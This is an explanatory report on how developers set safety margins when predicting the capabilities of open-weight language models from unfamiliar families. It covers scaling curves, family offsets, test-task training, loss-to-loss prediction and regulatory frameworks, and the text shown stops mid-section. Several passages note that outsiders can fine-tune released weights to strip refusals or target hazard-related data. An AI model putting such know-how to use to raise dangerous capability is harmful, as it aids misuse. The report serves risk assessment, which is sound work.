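# Safety margins for capability predictions about language models from new families and architectures

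## What a capability prediction is and when a release falls outside it

A capability prediction estimates how well a language model will do on a test that nobody has yet run on it. Developers use these predictions to plan training runs and to judge in advance whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Usually, an analyst fits a curve relating existing models' test scores to the amount of computation used to train them, then reads the new model's likely score off the curve.

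The method is reliable when the new model resembles the old ones, but new models often differ. A new developer may publish a model with a different internal design and different training text, and the curve then includes no data on how such models behave. To use the prediction as an upper limit on what the model can do, someone has to decide how much to add to it. This amount is the margin, and the prediction plus the margin is the stated bound.

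### Models, families and scores

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, using billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, produces a base model. In this stage, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens and adjusts the parameters to reduce its prediction error, or loss.

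Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, usually much shorter than the original training. A developer may fine-tune a base model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune it to comply with such requests.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right.

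A model family consists of models of different sizes that share the same data, tokenizer, architecture (the layout of the network) and training method. Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters form such a family. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) defines a family as a set of models that differ only in their number of parameters and training tokens. Fitted families are those whose scores were used to fit the curve, and all other families are unseen. A sibling of the release is another model from the same family, usually a smaller one.

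### From training compute to a predicted score

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that pretraining takes. The standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter and token to make each prediction, and four to work out how to correct it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on AI models include a worked case, which the news site PPC Land reproduces: a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens used 7.5 × 10²² operations. The formula gives the same figure.

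PPC Land quotes the Commission as saying that it uses compute because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. But a small model trained on a lot of text can have the same C as a large model trained on little, and C does not reflect the quality of the text.

To get from compute to a score, analysts commonly use an S-shaped curve. Scores stay low while models are small, climb through the middle, and flatten as they near 100%. The logit, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p) for a score p, turns that curve into a straight line:

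logit(score) = a + b log₁₀(C)

The slope b is the rise in logits for each tenfold increase in compute. With a = −48 and b = 2, for example, 10²⁴ operations give a logit of 0, or a score of 50%, and 10²⁵ operations give a logit of 2, or 88%.

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built rules of this kind from about 100 public models. Several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in fact followed smooth S-shaped curves and could be predicted from smaller models. However, families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, which makes unseen families harder to predict.

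### Why open weights call for an upper bound

A developer that releases open weights publishes the model's trained parameters. Meta announced in August 2026 that it would do this with Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Anyone can then download, inspect and modify the model (Fortune, 2026).

A prediction for such a release has to cover both the model as released and what it can do after other people fine-tune it, connect it to tools and remove its refusals. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing the risk, so its evaluations need to be conservative. OpenAI tested worst-case fine-tuning on its gpt-oss model before releasing the weights, according to a third-party summary, BrainAI Pro's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight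 LLMs* (2025).

Predicting too high and predicting too low also have different consequences. If the prediction is too high, the developer runs extra tests, delays the release or keeps back weights that it could safely have published. Users and outside researchers lose something, but the developer can reverse its decision later. If the prediction is too low, the developer may publish weights that it should have kept back, and nobody can recall them once other people have downloaded them.

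In August 2026, OpenAI said that its closed model Astra, then unreleased, might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI could act on this upward revision because it still held the only copy of the model, whereas the same revision would have come too late if the weights had already been released openly.

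The number a developer should state depends on how much worse it is for the bound to be too low than too high. Suppose each point by which the bound falls short of the true score does 19 times as much harm as each point by which it overshoots. The bound that minimizes average harm is then the one that the true score has a 95% chance of staying below, because 19/(19+1) = 0.95. If both errors were equally harmful, the best bound would be the median of the likely scores, which the true score exceeds half the time.

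### Ways a release can lie outside the fit

A release can depart from the fitted families in several respects, and a new developer's first model may depart in all of them.

- The family may be new. Small differences in a recipe can matter: Choshen and colleagues mention two versions of one model, Pythia 6.9B, whose losses differ by 40% because the developers had fixed inconsistencies in their code.
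- The architecture may be new. If every fitted family is dense, meaning that a model uses all its parameters for every token, the curve contains no evidence about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them for each token.
- The tokenizer may be new. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens lowers D, and so C, by 10%. At a slope of 2 that moves the prediction by less than 0.1 logits. The greater difficulty is that loss per token stops being comparable between models, which is why analysts convert it to bits per byte of text.
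- The data mix may be new. In the experiments that Choshen and colleagues surveyed, training on a different kind of data changed loss by about 10%, and different mixes changed it by 6% or less. A shift towards biology papers or computer code could matter more on a test of exactly those subjects.
- The release may use more compute than any fitted model, so that the analyst has to extend the curve past its last point.
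- The release may come later. Training methods improve, and published test questions find their way into training text, so a curve from last year's models can be too low for this year's.

### Noise, offset and a change in the rule

When a prediction misses, the miss has up to three parts, and they call for different remedies.

Noise within a family is the scatter that remains when the recipe stays the same. Choshen and colleagues, who collected data on 485 models, report that a different random starting point can change a model's loss by up to 4%. Their predictions of loss typically got no closer than about 4%. Benchmarks add their own scatter. On a 200-question test, a model with a true score of 50% will typically score 3.5 percentage points above or below that. Developers can reduce the benchmark scatter by adding questions and repeating runs.

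The family offset is how far a model family sits above or below the common trend at equal compute. On the logit scale, it is the same at every model size, so results from one model can reveal the offset for others in its family.

If the rule changes, shifting the old line up or down does not make it fit the new family. The new family's slope may be steeper, or its scores may follow a curve of a different shape. The following numbers, invented for illustration, compare an offset of one logit with a change in slope from 2 to 3.

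| Family | Score at 10²³ | Score at 10²⁴ | Score at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the common trend (slope 2) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Offset of +1 logit (slope 2) | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Steeper rule (slope 3) | 5% | 50% | 95% |

The two unusual families both end at 95%, but their small siblings deviate from the trend in opposite directions. In the family with the offset, a sibling at 10²³ operations scores well above the trend, so the developer knows to raise the bound. In the steeper family, the sibling scores below the trend. A developer who mistakes this for a negative offset will lower the prediction at 10²⁵ from 88% to 73%. Because the model will score 95%, testing a single sibling, which protects well against an offset, here increases the error from 7 to 22 percentage points.

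Slopes differ between real families, at least for loss. Choshen and colleagues predict loss with the formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β, in which E is a family's baseline and the other four numbers describe how fast loss falls as parameters (N) and tokens (D) increase. All five numbers often differed dramatically between families. Even so, when they fixed the effect of model size at values from earlier research, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 1-billion-parameter versions with an error below 1%. The same approach failed across larger gaps in model size. For the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, the error was 15% when they started from a 30-billion-parameter sibling, 25% from 13 billion and 37% from 8.7 billion. These errors in loss do not convert directly into benchmark points.

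### Safety margins in the EU Code and in company frameworks

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, deals with safety margins. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

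Developers who sign the Code define risk tiers by model capabilities and add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and safeguards that people get around. The developer reports the details to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Evaluators must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and the Code's list of techniques includes fine-tuning.

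Historical accuracy is the easiest item here for a forecaster to quantify. The forecaster can collect past predictions for unseen families, measure how far off they were, and set the margin accordingly. The Code does not prescribe this or any other calculation, and it gives no figure.

The Code also lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, and no known difference may materially raise the risk. Here too the developer must add "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model. Because the comparison uses measured scores, it helps only once the model exists. The Code assumes that developers know their own earlier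 models well enough to use them as references. A newcomer without earlier models must use another developer's, and needs sufficient visibility into that model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to require a sixfold buffer between its current models and the next capability threshold. In the October 2024 entry of the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it dropped the figure because "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to support a precise one. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) also acknowledges that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead. If the buffer is read as six times the compute, it adds 1.6 logits at a slope of 2, which raises a prediction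 of 50% to 83%. At a slope of 1, it raises the same prediction only to 69%. A fixed buffer in compute therefore doesn't determine the margin in score unless the slope is known.

Other companies describe a margin without giving its size. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It adjusts them if progress is faster than its "safety buffer" allows for, but gives no figure for that buffer. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta compares each planned model with a "reference class" of its own and other developers' models, chosen by factors such as expected capabilities and compute. This is close to predicting an unseen family from fitted ones, but Meta does not explain how similar a model must be to belong to the class, or what margin to add when it is not similar enough. A sample framework from METR (2025),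 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls for "appropriate safety margins" without further detail. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August 2026, according to Axios.

### An invented release

In an invented example, a new developer publishes the weights of a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token. The developer pretrained the model on 15 trillion tokens with a new tokenizer. An analyst has fitted an S-shaped rule to 20 families of dense models, and the rule predicts that the new model will score 50% on a hazard-related test, which measures knowledge or skills that someone could use to cause serious harm.

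The model's training compute is 6 × 20 billion × 15 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, based on its active parameters, and ten times that based on all of them. At the lower figure, compute alone would not bring the release under the safety chapter of the EU Code. A prediction of 50% is a logit of 0, so a margin of one logit gives a stated bound of 73%, two logits give 88%, and three give 95%.

Others may also fine-tune the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model may count as a provider with their own duties, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. For the invented release, a third is 6 × 10²³ operations, enough to train on another 5 trillion tokens. At a slope of 2, that much more general training would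 add 0.25 logits and raise the predicted score from 50% to 56%. Training on text chosen for the hazard could raise it much further, by an amount that cannot be determined from compute alone.

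## The view that model families differ by an offset

The simplest view is that an unseen family follows the same rule as every other family and differs only in its offset. On the logit scale, the families then form parallel lines, and testing one model from a new family is enough to determine the height of its line.

If this view is right, the margin for an unseen family has to cover one unknown number, the family's offset. The offsets of known families show how large it can be, provided that the new one is like a random draw from them. The evidence comes from fitting one rule to many families, and from giving different families the same extra training to see whether the gaps between them closed.

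### A few dimensions of capability

The view goes back to Ruan, who with Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. These included MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge; GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems; HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely ending for a short description; and HumanEval, in which it writes short computer programs.

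The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted averages of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first was close to a general average of all the tests, the second gave most weight to maths and code, and the third mainly reflected programming.

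Three equations connect these capabilities with compute and with test scores. Written for scores instead of errors, they are:

- B_i ≈ γ_i · S. A model's score on standard benchmark i is a weighted sum of its capabilities S, which here are three numbers.
- S ≈ θ_f log(C) + ν_f. Capabilities rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C. Each family f has its own starting level ν_f and its own rate of improvement θ_f.
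- logit(score) ≈ β · S + α. The score on some further test depends only on the model's capabilities, and β and α are the same for all families.

Putting the second equation into the third gives logit(score) = a_f + b_f log(C), which is the usual S-shaped rule with a separate intercept a_f and slope b_f for each family. Ruan's claim that families differ in efficiency is therefore less restrictive than the offset view, because θ_f, and with it the slope, can also differ. Within families that kept to one recipe, compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the main capability. That result supports a straight line for each family, but the slopes could still differ between families.

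### Converting an offset into compute

An efficiency difference is easier to picture as an amount of compute. Ruan therefore asks how much compute a reference family would need to match a given model. The answer is the model's "equivalent FLOPs", where FLOPs are arithmetic operations:

log(C_eq) = (β · S + α − a_ref) / b_ref

The numbers a_ref and b_ref are the intercept and slope of the reference family, for which Ruan chose Llama 2. Suppose the reference line has an intercept of −48 and a slope of 2 per tenfold increase in compute, and a model trained with 10²⁴ operations has capabilities that correspond to a logit of 0.95. Its equivalent compute is 10^((0.95 + 48)/2), or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so it is about three times as efficient as the reference family.

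Conversely, a family that is three times as compute-efficient as the trend has an offset of b × log₁₀(3), or 0.48 times the slope. How many points this adds depends on the slope and the score the trend predicts.

| Slope | Offset in logits | Trend predicts 12% | Trend predicts 50% | Trend predicts 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 18% | 62% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 26% | 72% | 95% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 36% | 81% | 97% |

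At a slope of 2, threefold efficiency uses up almost all of a one-logit margin. For the invented release with a predicted score of 50%, the stated bound with this margin is 73%, and the model would score 72%.

Gaps of this size occur between real families. The following models all come from the data Ruan collected, and their compute differs by at most a factor of 1.5.

| Model | Training compute (10²² operations) | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
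|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 7.1 | 27% | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 | 44% | 78% | 13% |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 9.3 | 32% | 47% | 34% |
| Qwen 7B | 10.1 | 60% | 78% | 32% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 10.6 | 31% | 61% | 34% |
| Yi 6B | 10.8 | 64% | 77% | 16% |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU. OPT 66B did barely better, while Yi 6B reached 64%. At a slope of 2, Yi's extra compute would raise OPT's score only to 35%. On HellaSwag, however, the two models are one point apart. StarCoderBase, which was trained mainly on code, and CodeLlama, which was given additional training on code, are near the bottom on MMLU and at the top on HumanEval.

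A family therefore has different offsets on different tests. Qwen1.5 4B matched Falcon 40B's MMLU score of about 57% with less than a quarter of the compute. But on HellaSwag, Qwen1.5 only matched Falcon 40B's score of 85% at 32B, with more than three times Falcon's compute. A developer who measures the offset on a test of general knowledge can't assume that it holds for a test of laboratory skills.

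### Forecasts that start from the model's own scores

Ruan tested the approach by fitting it to 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, and forecasting the performance of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability. For two arithmetic tasks, Ruan cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the models used for fitting already had near-perfect scores. On all four tasks, forecasts based on capabilities were much more accurate than forecasts based on compute.

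The researchers also forecast how well models would act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. They held back the top tenth of models, including GPT-4, on each of two agent benchmarks and accurately predicted their scores from weaker models.

In May 2024, Ruan et al. published the formulas they had fitted in "Observational Scaling Laws" and committed to testing them on future models. By September 1 they had 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The formulas' forecasts were reasonable and more accurate than forecasts based on compute, although they were somewhat off for maths problems that the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. This is good evidence that the relation between capabilities and scores carries over to later models, but several of the eight families, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Yi-1.5, were successors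 to families in the original fit.

All these forecasts use the target model's own benchmark scores as input. GPT-4's scores on standard tests determine its capabilities S, and S determines the forecast of its score as an agent. Training compute doesn't enter the calculation, so neither does the family's offset. If a family is unusually efficient, its standard scores are already high. The researchers clarified this in their paper in July 2024.

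The method cannot help before training, because the model has no scores yet. It is more useful just before an open release, when the developer can run standard tests on the finished model. The developer could then forecast the model's score on a hazard-related test that is too expensive or dangerous to run in full.

Such a forecast still assumes that the standard tests capture the skills that the hazard-related test requires. Ruan found that a forecast for transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet caught the general rise in performance but did not match the actual trend, possibly because no standard benchmark covered the skill. The same problem could arise with a model trained on an unusual amount of virology. Its standard scores would hardly change, so the forecast would be too low.

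### Sloth: a separate intercept and a shared slope

To predict a larger model's capabilities before anyone trains it, the rule has to include the offset. *Sloth* (Skills Scaling Laws; Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule whose offset can be estimated from a single small model from the same family.

Sloth calculates a score in three steps. For a model from family i with s parameters and t training tokens, the level of each skill k is

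θ_ik = α_ik + β_k1 log(s) + β_k2 log(t) + β_k3 log(s) log(t)

Only the intercept α_ik differs between families. They share the three β values, which describe how fast the skill improves with size and data. This is the strict form of the offset view, with one offset per skill. According to Maia Polo and colleagues, the intercept captures everything particular to the family, such as the quality of its data and its later training.

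The second step combines the skills into a value for each benchmark j:

η_ij = Λ_j1 θ_i1 + Λ_j2 θ_i2 + … + b_j

The weights Λ state how much each skill matters for that benchmark. In the last step, an S-shaped curve σ_j turns the value into a score:

score = γ_j + (1 − γ_j) σ_j(η_ij)

Here γ_j is the score that guessing would give, for example 25% with four answer choices. The curve can be the standard logistic one or a rising curve whose shape is fitted to each benchmark.

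Sloth uses size and tokens as separate inputs, so it can make different predictions for models with the same compute. The shared skills also reduce the number of parameters to estimate. With 12 benchmarks, 30 families and three skills, Sloth has 159 parameters, compared with 396 for a rule that uses only compute but gives each family an intercept on each benchmark.

When the researchers fitted three skills, they labelled them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mostly on model size, while knowledge depended strongly on both size and training tokens. Instruction tuning greatly improved instruction following and had mixed effects on the other two skills, so Sloth treats the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model as separate families with separate intercepts.

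Maia Polo and colleagues tested the rule on the 12 benchmarks of two public leaderboards. They took one family at a time, kept only its smallest model in the fit, and predicted the larger ones. When testing a family's base version, they also removed its instruction-tuned version, and vice versa, so that the scores of such a close relative could not inform the prediction.

The results for Yi-1.5, a family of models with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters from the Chinese company 01.AI, show how much an intercept can matter. The errors are in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks of the first leaderboard.

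| Rule | Same intercept for all families | Own intercept for Yi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Sloth with three skills | 6.1 | 1.7 |

Testing the 6-billion-parameter model removed most of the error in predicting the other two. Sloth's error also fell for two families of coding models, from 14.4 to 5.3 points for CodeLlama and from 14.9 to 9.5 for DeepSeek-Coder.

Using a sibling model to estimate a family's intercept can also make predictions worse. For one of the 19 families tested on the first leaderboard, giving the family its own intercept raised Sloth's error from 1.5 to 7.6 points. This can happen if the slopes differ between families, or if the smallest model scores close to chance on several tests, because such scores give little information about the intercept.

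The researchers also kept the two smallest siblings in the fit, which let them estimate a separate slope for each family. For Yi-1.5, the compute-only rule missed by 6.5 points when fitted with the family's own slope and intercept, compared with 2.3 points when it used a shared slope and one sibling. The tests are not quite the same, because with two siblings in the fit, only the 34-billion-parameter model remained to be predicted. Even so, two small models of similar size give a poor estimate of a slope, and a slope borrowed from other families can work better even if it is slightly wrong.

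An unseen family has no models in the fit, so the analyst has to use an intercept that all families share. Sloth with a shared intercept did about as well as the full version on some benchmarks but much worse on others, as the figures for the coding families suggest. These figures may make the shared intercept look more accurate than it would be for an unseen family, because the fit still included the smallest model from the family being predicted.

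Maia Polo and colleagues say Sloth's main limitation is that it usually needs data from at least one model in the family. They add that the learned curves are not guaranteed to work for a model very different from those used to fit them. A developer releasing its first model can therefore use Sloth to choose which small model to train and test, but cannot get the missing offset from it.

An average error is also not enough to set an upper bound, because it does not show how often the predictions were too low. In the researchers' plots, one competing method, which forecasts Ruan's components from compute, often gave curves that were too flat. It underestimated the larger Yi-1.5 models on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

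### What the offset contains

An offset could come from better data, a better architecture or better training methods, but it could also come from training on questions like those in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that such training explains much of the gap between older and newer families.

Training on the test task means using what is known about a test to choose the training data. Qwen's developers, for example, included instruction data in pretraining, and Llama 3's developers chose their data mix partly by its effect on benchmarks. This practice differs from contamination, a form of cheating in which a developer puts the actual test questions into the training data.

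The researchers took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and split them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later. They then fitted the rule

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. A rise of 19 points from 40% to 59% is 0.77 logits, which at a slope of 2 corresponds to 2.4 times the compute.

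Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. They trained each model on the data three times, which took very little compute compared with pretraining. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was small and not statistically significant on either test. The older models had improved far more than the newer ones, often from scores no better than guessing.

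Three further checks support the explanation:

- The researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models, and this produced a lead similar to that of the newer families. Fine-tuning all the models removed it again.
- On HellaSwag and on ARC, a test of school science, newer models had no significant lead. The usual scoring for these tests looks at which answer the model finds most probable, without listing the choices. When the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, a large lead appeared.
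- When they scored MMLU without listing the choices, the lead disappeared. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more.

This would also explain why OPT 66B and Yi 6B are so far apart on MMLU and so close on HellaSwag. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three families directly. Before fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 was ahead of Llama 2 at every level of compute, and all the Pythia models were at chance on MMLU. After fine-tuning, the three followed very similar trends. Commenting on Ruan's work, they write that training on the test task is a highly effective way, and possibly the main way, to raise a family's compute efficiency.

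This much fine-tuning removed differences between families, but it didn't make all models look alike regardless of what they had learned before. Fine-tuned scores still rose steadily with pretraining compute. In an experiment with the older models, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples.

Old and new models could still differ by a few points even though the difference was not statistically significant, and individual families could differ even if the averages for old and new models agree. The main analysis covers only two subjects, both with plentiful practice material, although the researchers report similar results on five harder benchmarks and for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

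Developers can also choose pretraining data to improve a model's results on a particular test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. A classifier trained on these scores then ranks the whole pool of documents, and the developer can keep the best matches. A developer could use questions about a hazard as the examples, and the resulting model family would have a large offset on that hazard and perhaps ordinary scores elsewhere.

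### Advantages that remain after equal training

Some offsets do not come from practice with a format. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better answers, to give models equal preparation without a separate training set. Each model first practised on one question with a known answer. It then practised on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, and the training rewarded the answer it gave most often to each question.

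Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter maths model from the Qwen2.5 family and to several versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions had a reported average lead of 27 points over the base model, but almost none of it remained after equal preparation. Versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, however, kept a consistent advantage. These models were trained on the outputs of a stronger model, which is known as distillation, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this can add ability that practice alone does not.

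These comparisons are between versions of one pretrained model, so they do not show how far two pretraining recipes can differ. Ruan's data include a more extreme case. Phi-1.5, a model trained on synthetic text, scored 44% on MMLU with 1.2 × 10²¹ training operations, and Llama 2 7B reached the same score with 72 times as many. Part of the difference arises because the estimate for Phi-1.5 leaves out the compute other models used to generate its training text. Exposure to the test format during training may also explain part of it. Even so, an analyst who uses 6ND to estimate compute for such a family will underestimate its capability. At a slope of 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, a factor of 72 is 3.7 logits, enough to turn a predicted 50% into 98%.

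### Bounds on fine-tuned capability

The bound for an open release has to cover later fine-tuning, so an analyst should fine-tune the models in the fitted families before scoring them, then fit the curve to those scores. If equal fine-tuning closes most of the gaps between families, the offsets from this curve should be smaller than the offsets from a curve fitted to the original scores, and the margin should be smaller too.

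Fine-tuning may hardly lower the bound, because it also raises the curve. In an invented example, the original scores of the fitted families predict 50% for a new model, and their offsets require a margin of two logits, so the stated bound is 88%. After fine-tuning, the same families predict 65%, and their smaller offsets require a margin of one logit, so the stated bound is 83%. The developer mainly gains a bound on the right quantity.

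A low score before fine-tuning is weak evidence that a release is safe. The Pythia models scored no better than guessing on MMLU, but after a small amount of fine-tuning they followed the same trend as Qwen1.5. A developer who finds that a smaller model from the same family falls below the trend should therefore fine-tune it before lowering the bound for the larger model. A high score before fine-tuning deserves more weight, because anyone who downloads the model can use the capabilities it already has.

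Accuracy also depends on the choice of fine-tuning data. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its accuracy on 500 maths problems varied by more than 16%. A developer who tries only one dataset may pick a poor one and get a lower score than outsiders who try many and keep the best result. With the reinforcement-learning method, the choice of the single worked example changed accuracy by less than 1%.

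Outsiders may also need little material to use that method. Wang and Heckel tried it on a benchmark of real clinical cases, in which the model has to reach a diagnosis from a patient's history, examination and test results. The benchmark has no training set, and hiring experts to write one would be expensive. Base models scored poorly at first, but after this preparation they were about as accurate as human doctors. Many hazard-related tests also cover a specialised field and have no public training set. The lack of one is therefore no reason to expect a model to stay at its original score.

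Equal fine-tuning may also simplify the offset. After Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied it to 61 models on 24 benchmarks, the models ranked in nearly the same order across benchmarks, and a single number per model could reproduce almost the whole table of scores. Ruan needed three numbers for models that hadn't been fine-tuned this way. If the result extends to hazard-related tests, a developer could measure a family's offset on a harmless test after fine-tuning and use it for a hazard-related one.

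Even if a single number summarizes each model's capability, that number can depend on more than compute. A distilled family, for example, might do better on every test than its compute predicts. Its models would then share an offset that fine-tuning does not remove, and if none of them has been tested, the safety margin still has to cover that offset.

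## The view that pretraining data matters and architecture hardly does

A model's loss on ordinary text reflects much of what makes its family efficient, because a better architecture or better training methods lower the loss a developer can reach with the same compute. Anyone with the weights can measure that loss without knowing how the developer achieved it. Supporters of the second view therefore predict capability from measured loss instead of compute.

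Two model families with the same loss can still differ in capability. In experiments since 2024, most of this difference came from the pretraining text, and little came from architecture, tokenizer or model size. If this holds for new releases, the safety margin should be much wider for an unfamiliar data mix but only slightly wider for an unfamiliar architecture.

### Predicting one loss from another

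A loss-to-loss curve relates a model's loss on one body of text to its loss on another text or on a test. For a multiple-choice test, researchers usually give the model the question and measure how little probability it assigns to the correct answer. This loss can fall smoothly while accuracy is still no better than guessing.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets. Some datasets contained no computer code and one contained nothing else. The losses followed a shifted power law:

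L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

- L_x is the model's loss on a reference text, such as a sample of web pages, and L_y is its loss on another text or on a test.
- E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses, the lowest values a model could reach with unlimited size and unlimited training data of the same kind.
- K determines how strongly an improvement on the reference text carries over to the other loss.
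- κ determines the bend. At κ = 1 the curve is a straight line. Below 1, each further reduction in L_x lowers L_y by more than the one before, and above 1 by less.

For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and tested on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test, the fitted values are K = 4.68, κ = 0.36, E_x = 1.97 and E_y = 0.07. When the loss on FineWeb-Edu falls from 2.97 to 2.47, the formula gives a fall in test loss from 4.75 to 3.72. With a further fall half as large, to 2.22, it gives a test loss of 2.91. An analyst who drew a straight line through the first two points would expect 3.20 and so underestimate capability. The curve bends in this direction for most of the tests that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried.

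The curves also extrapolated well to models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest models used in the fit. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that when a curve fails, the cause is often a poor estimate of an irreducible loss. That loss is hard to estimate because no model in the fit comes close to reaching it.

### A change of training data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues studied the effect of changing the dataset by pairing models with the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training text. The same formula relates the losses of the two models in each pair. The table applies the study's fitted values to HellaSwag when the model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 2.62.

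| Training data | HellaSwag loss | Lowest loss the data allows |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.62 | 2.12 |
| FineWeb (general web pages) | 2.55 | 2.08 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| SlimPajama | 2.65 | 2.08 |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics) | 3.35 | 2.39 |
| StarCoder (computer code) | 3.46 | 2.48 |

Swapping any of the first four datasets for another would hardly change the results on this test. The models trained on mathematics or code do much worse at equal compute, and part of the gap would remain however large they became.

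In the other direction, models trained on web text with little or no code also improved more and more slowly on code as their web loss fell. Brandfonbrener and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so the limits they found apply only to models as pretrained. Even if removing hazardous biology from the pretraining text limited a model in a similar way, an outsider with the weights could fine-tune it on the missing text.

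Loss-to-loss curves also reduce the number of training runs needed to make predictions for a new dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues considered a developer who had already trained a large model on FineWeb-Edu and then trained only eight small models on another dataset. They then predicted the test losses of a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on the new data. The average error in loss (not accuracy) was 1.6% for HellaSwag, 2.8% for the humanities part of MMLU, 6.4% for its science and engineering part, and 10.2% for ARC-Easy. Extrapolating from compute with the eight small models alone gave errors of 1.7%, 4.4%, 5.9% and 14.3%, so the improvement is modest.

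### Changing one ingredient at a time

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one tokenizer throughout. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the curves shift when the architecture and tokenizer change too. It used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and typically fitted each curve to 200 to 800 of them.

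The researchers trained their own Llama and Mamba models with up to 420 million parameters, and also studied public GPT, Llama and Mamba models with up to 20 billion. GPT and Llama are transformers, which relate each token directly to the tokens before it. Mamba is a state-space model, which instead carries forward a running summary of fixed size. Comparing these two designs should reveal any effect of architecture on what a model learns from a given text.

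For each comparison, they changed one factor and matched the models on the other two:

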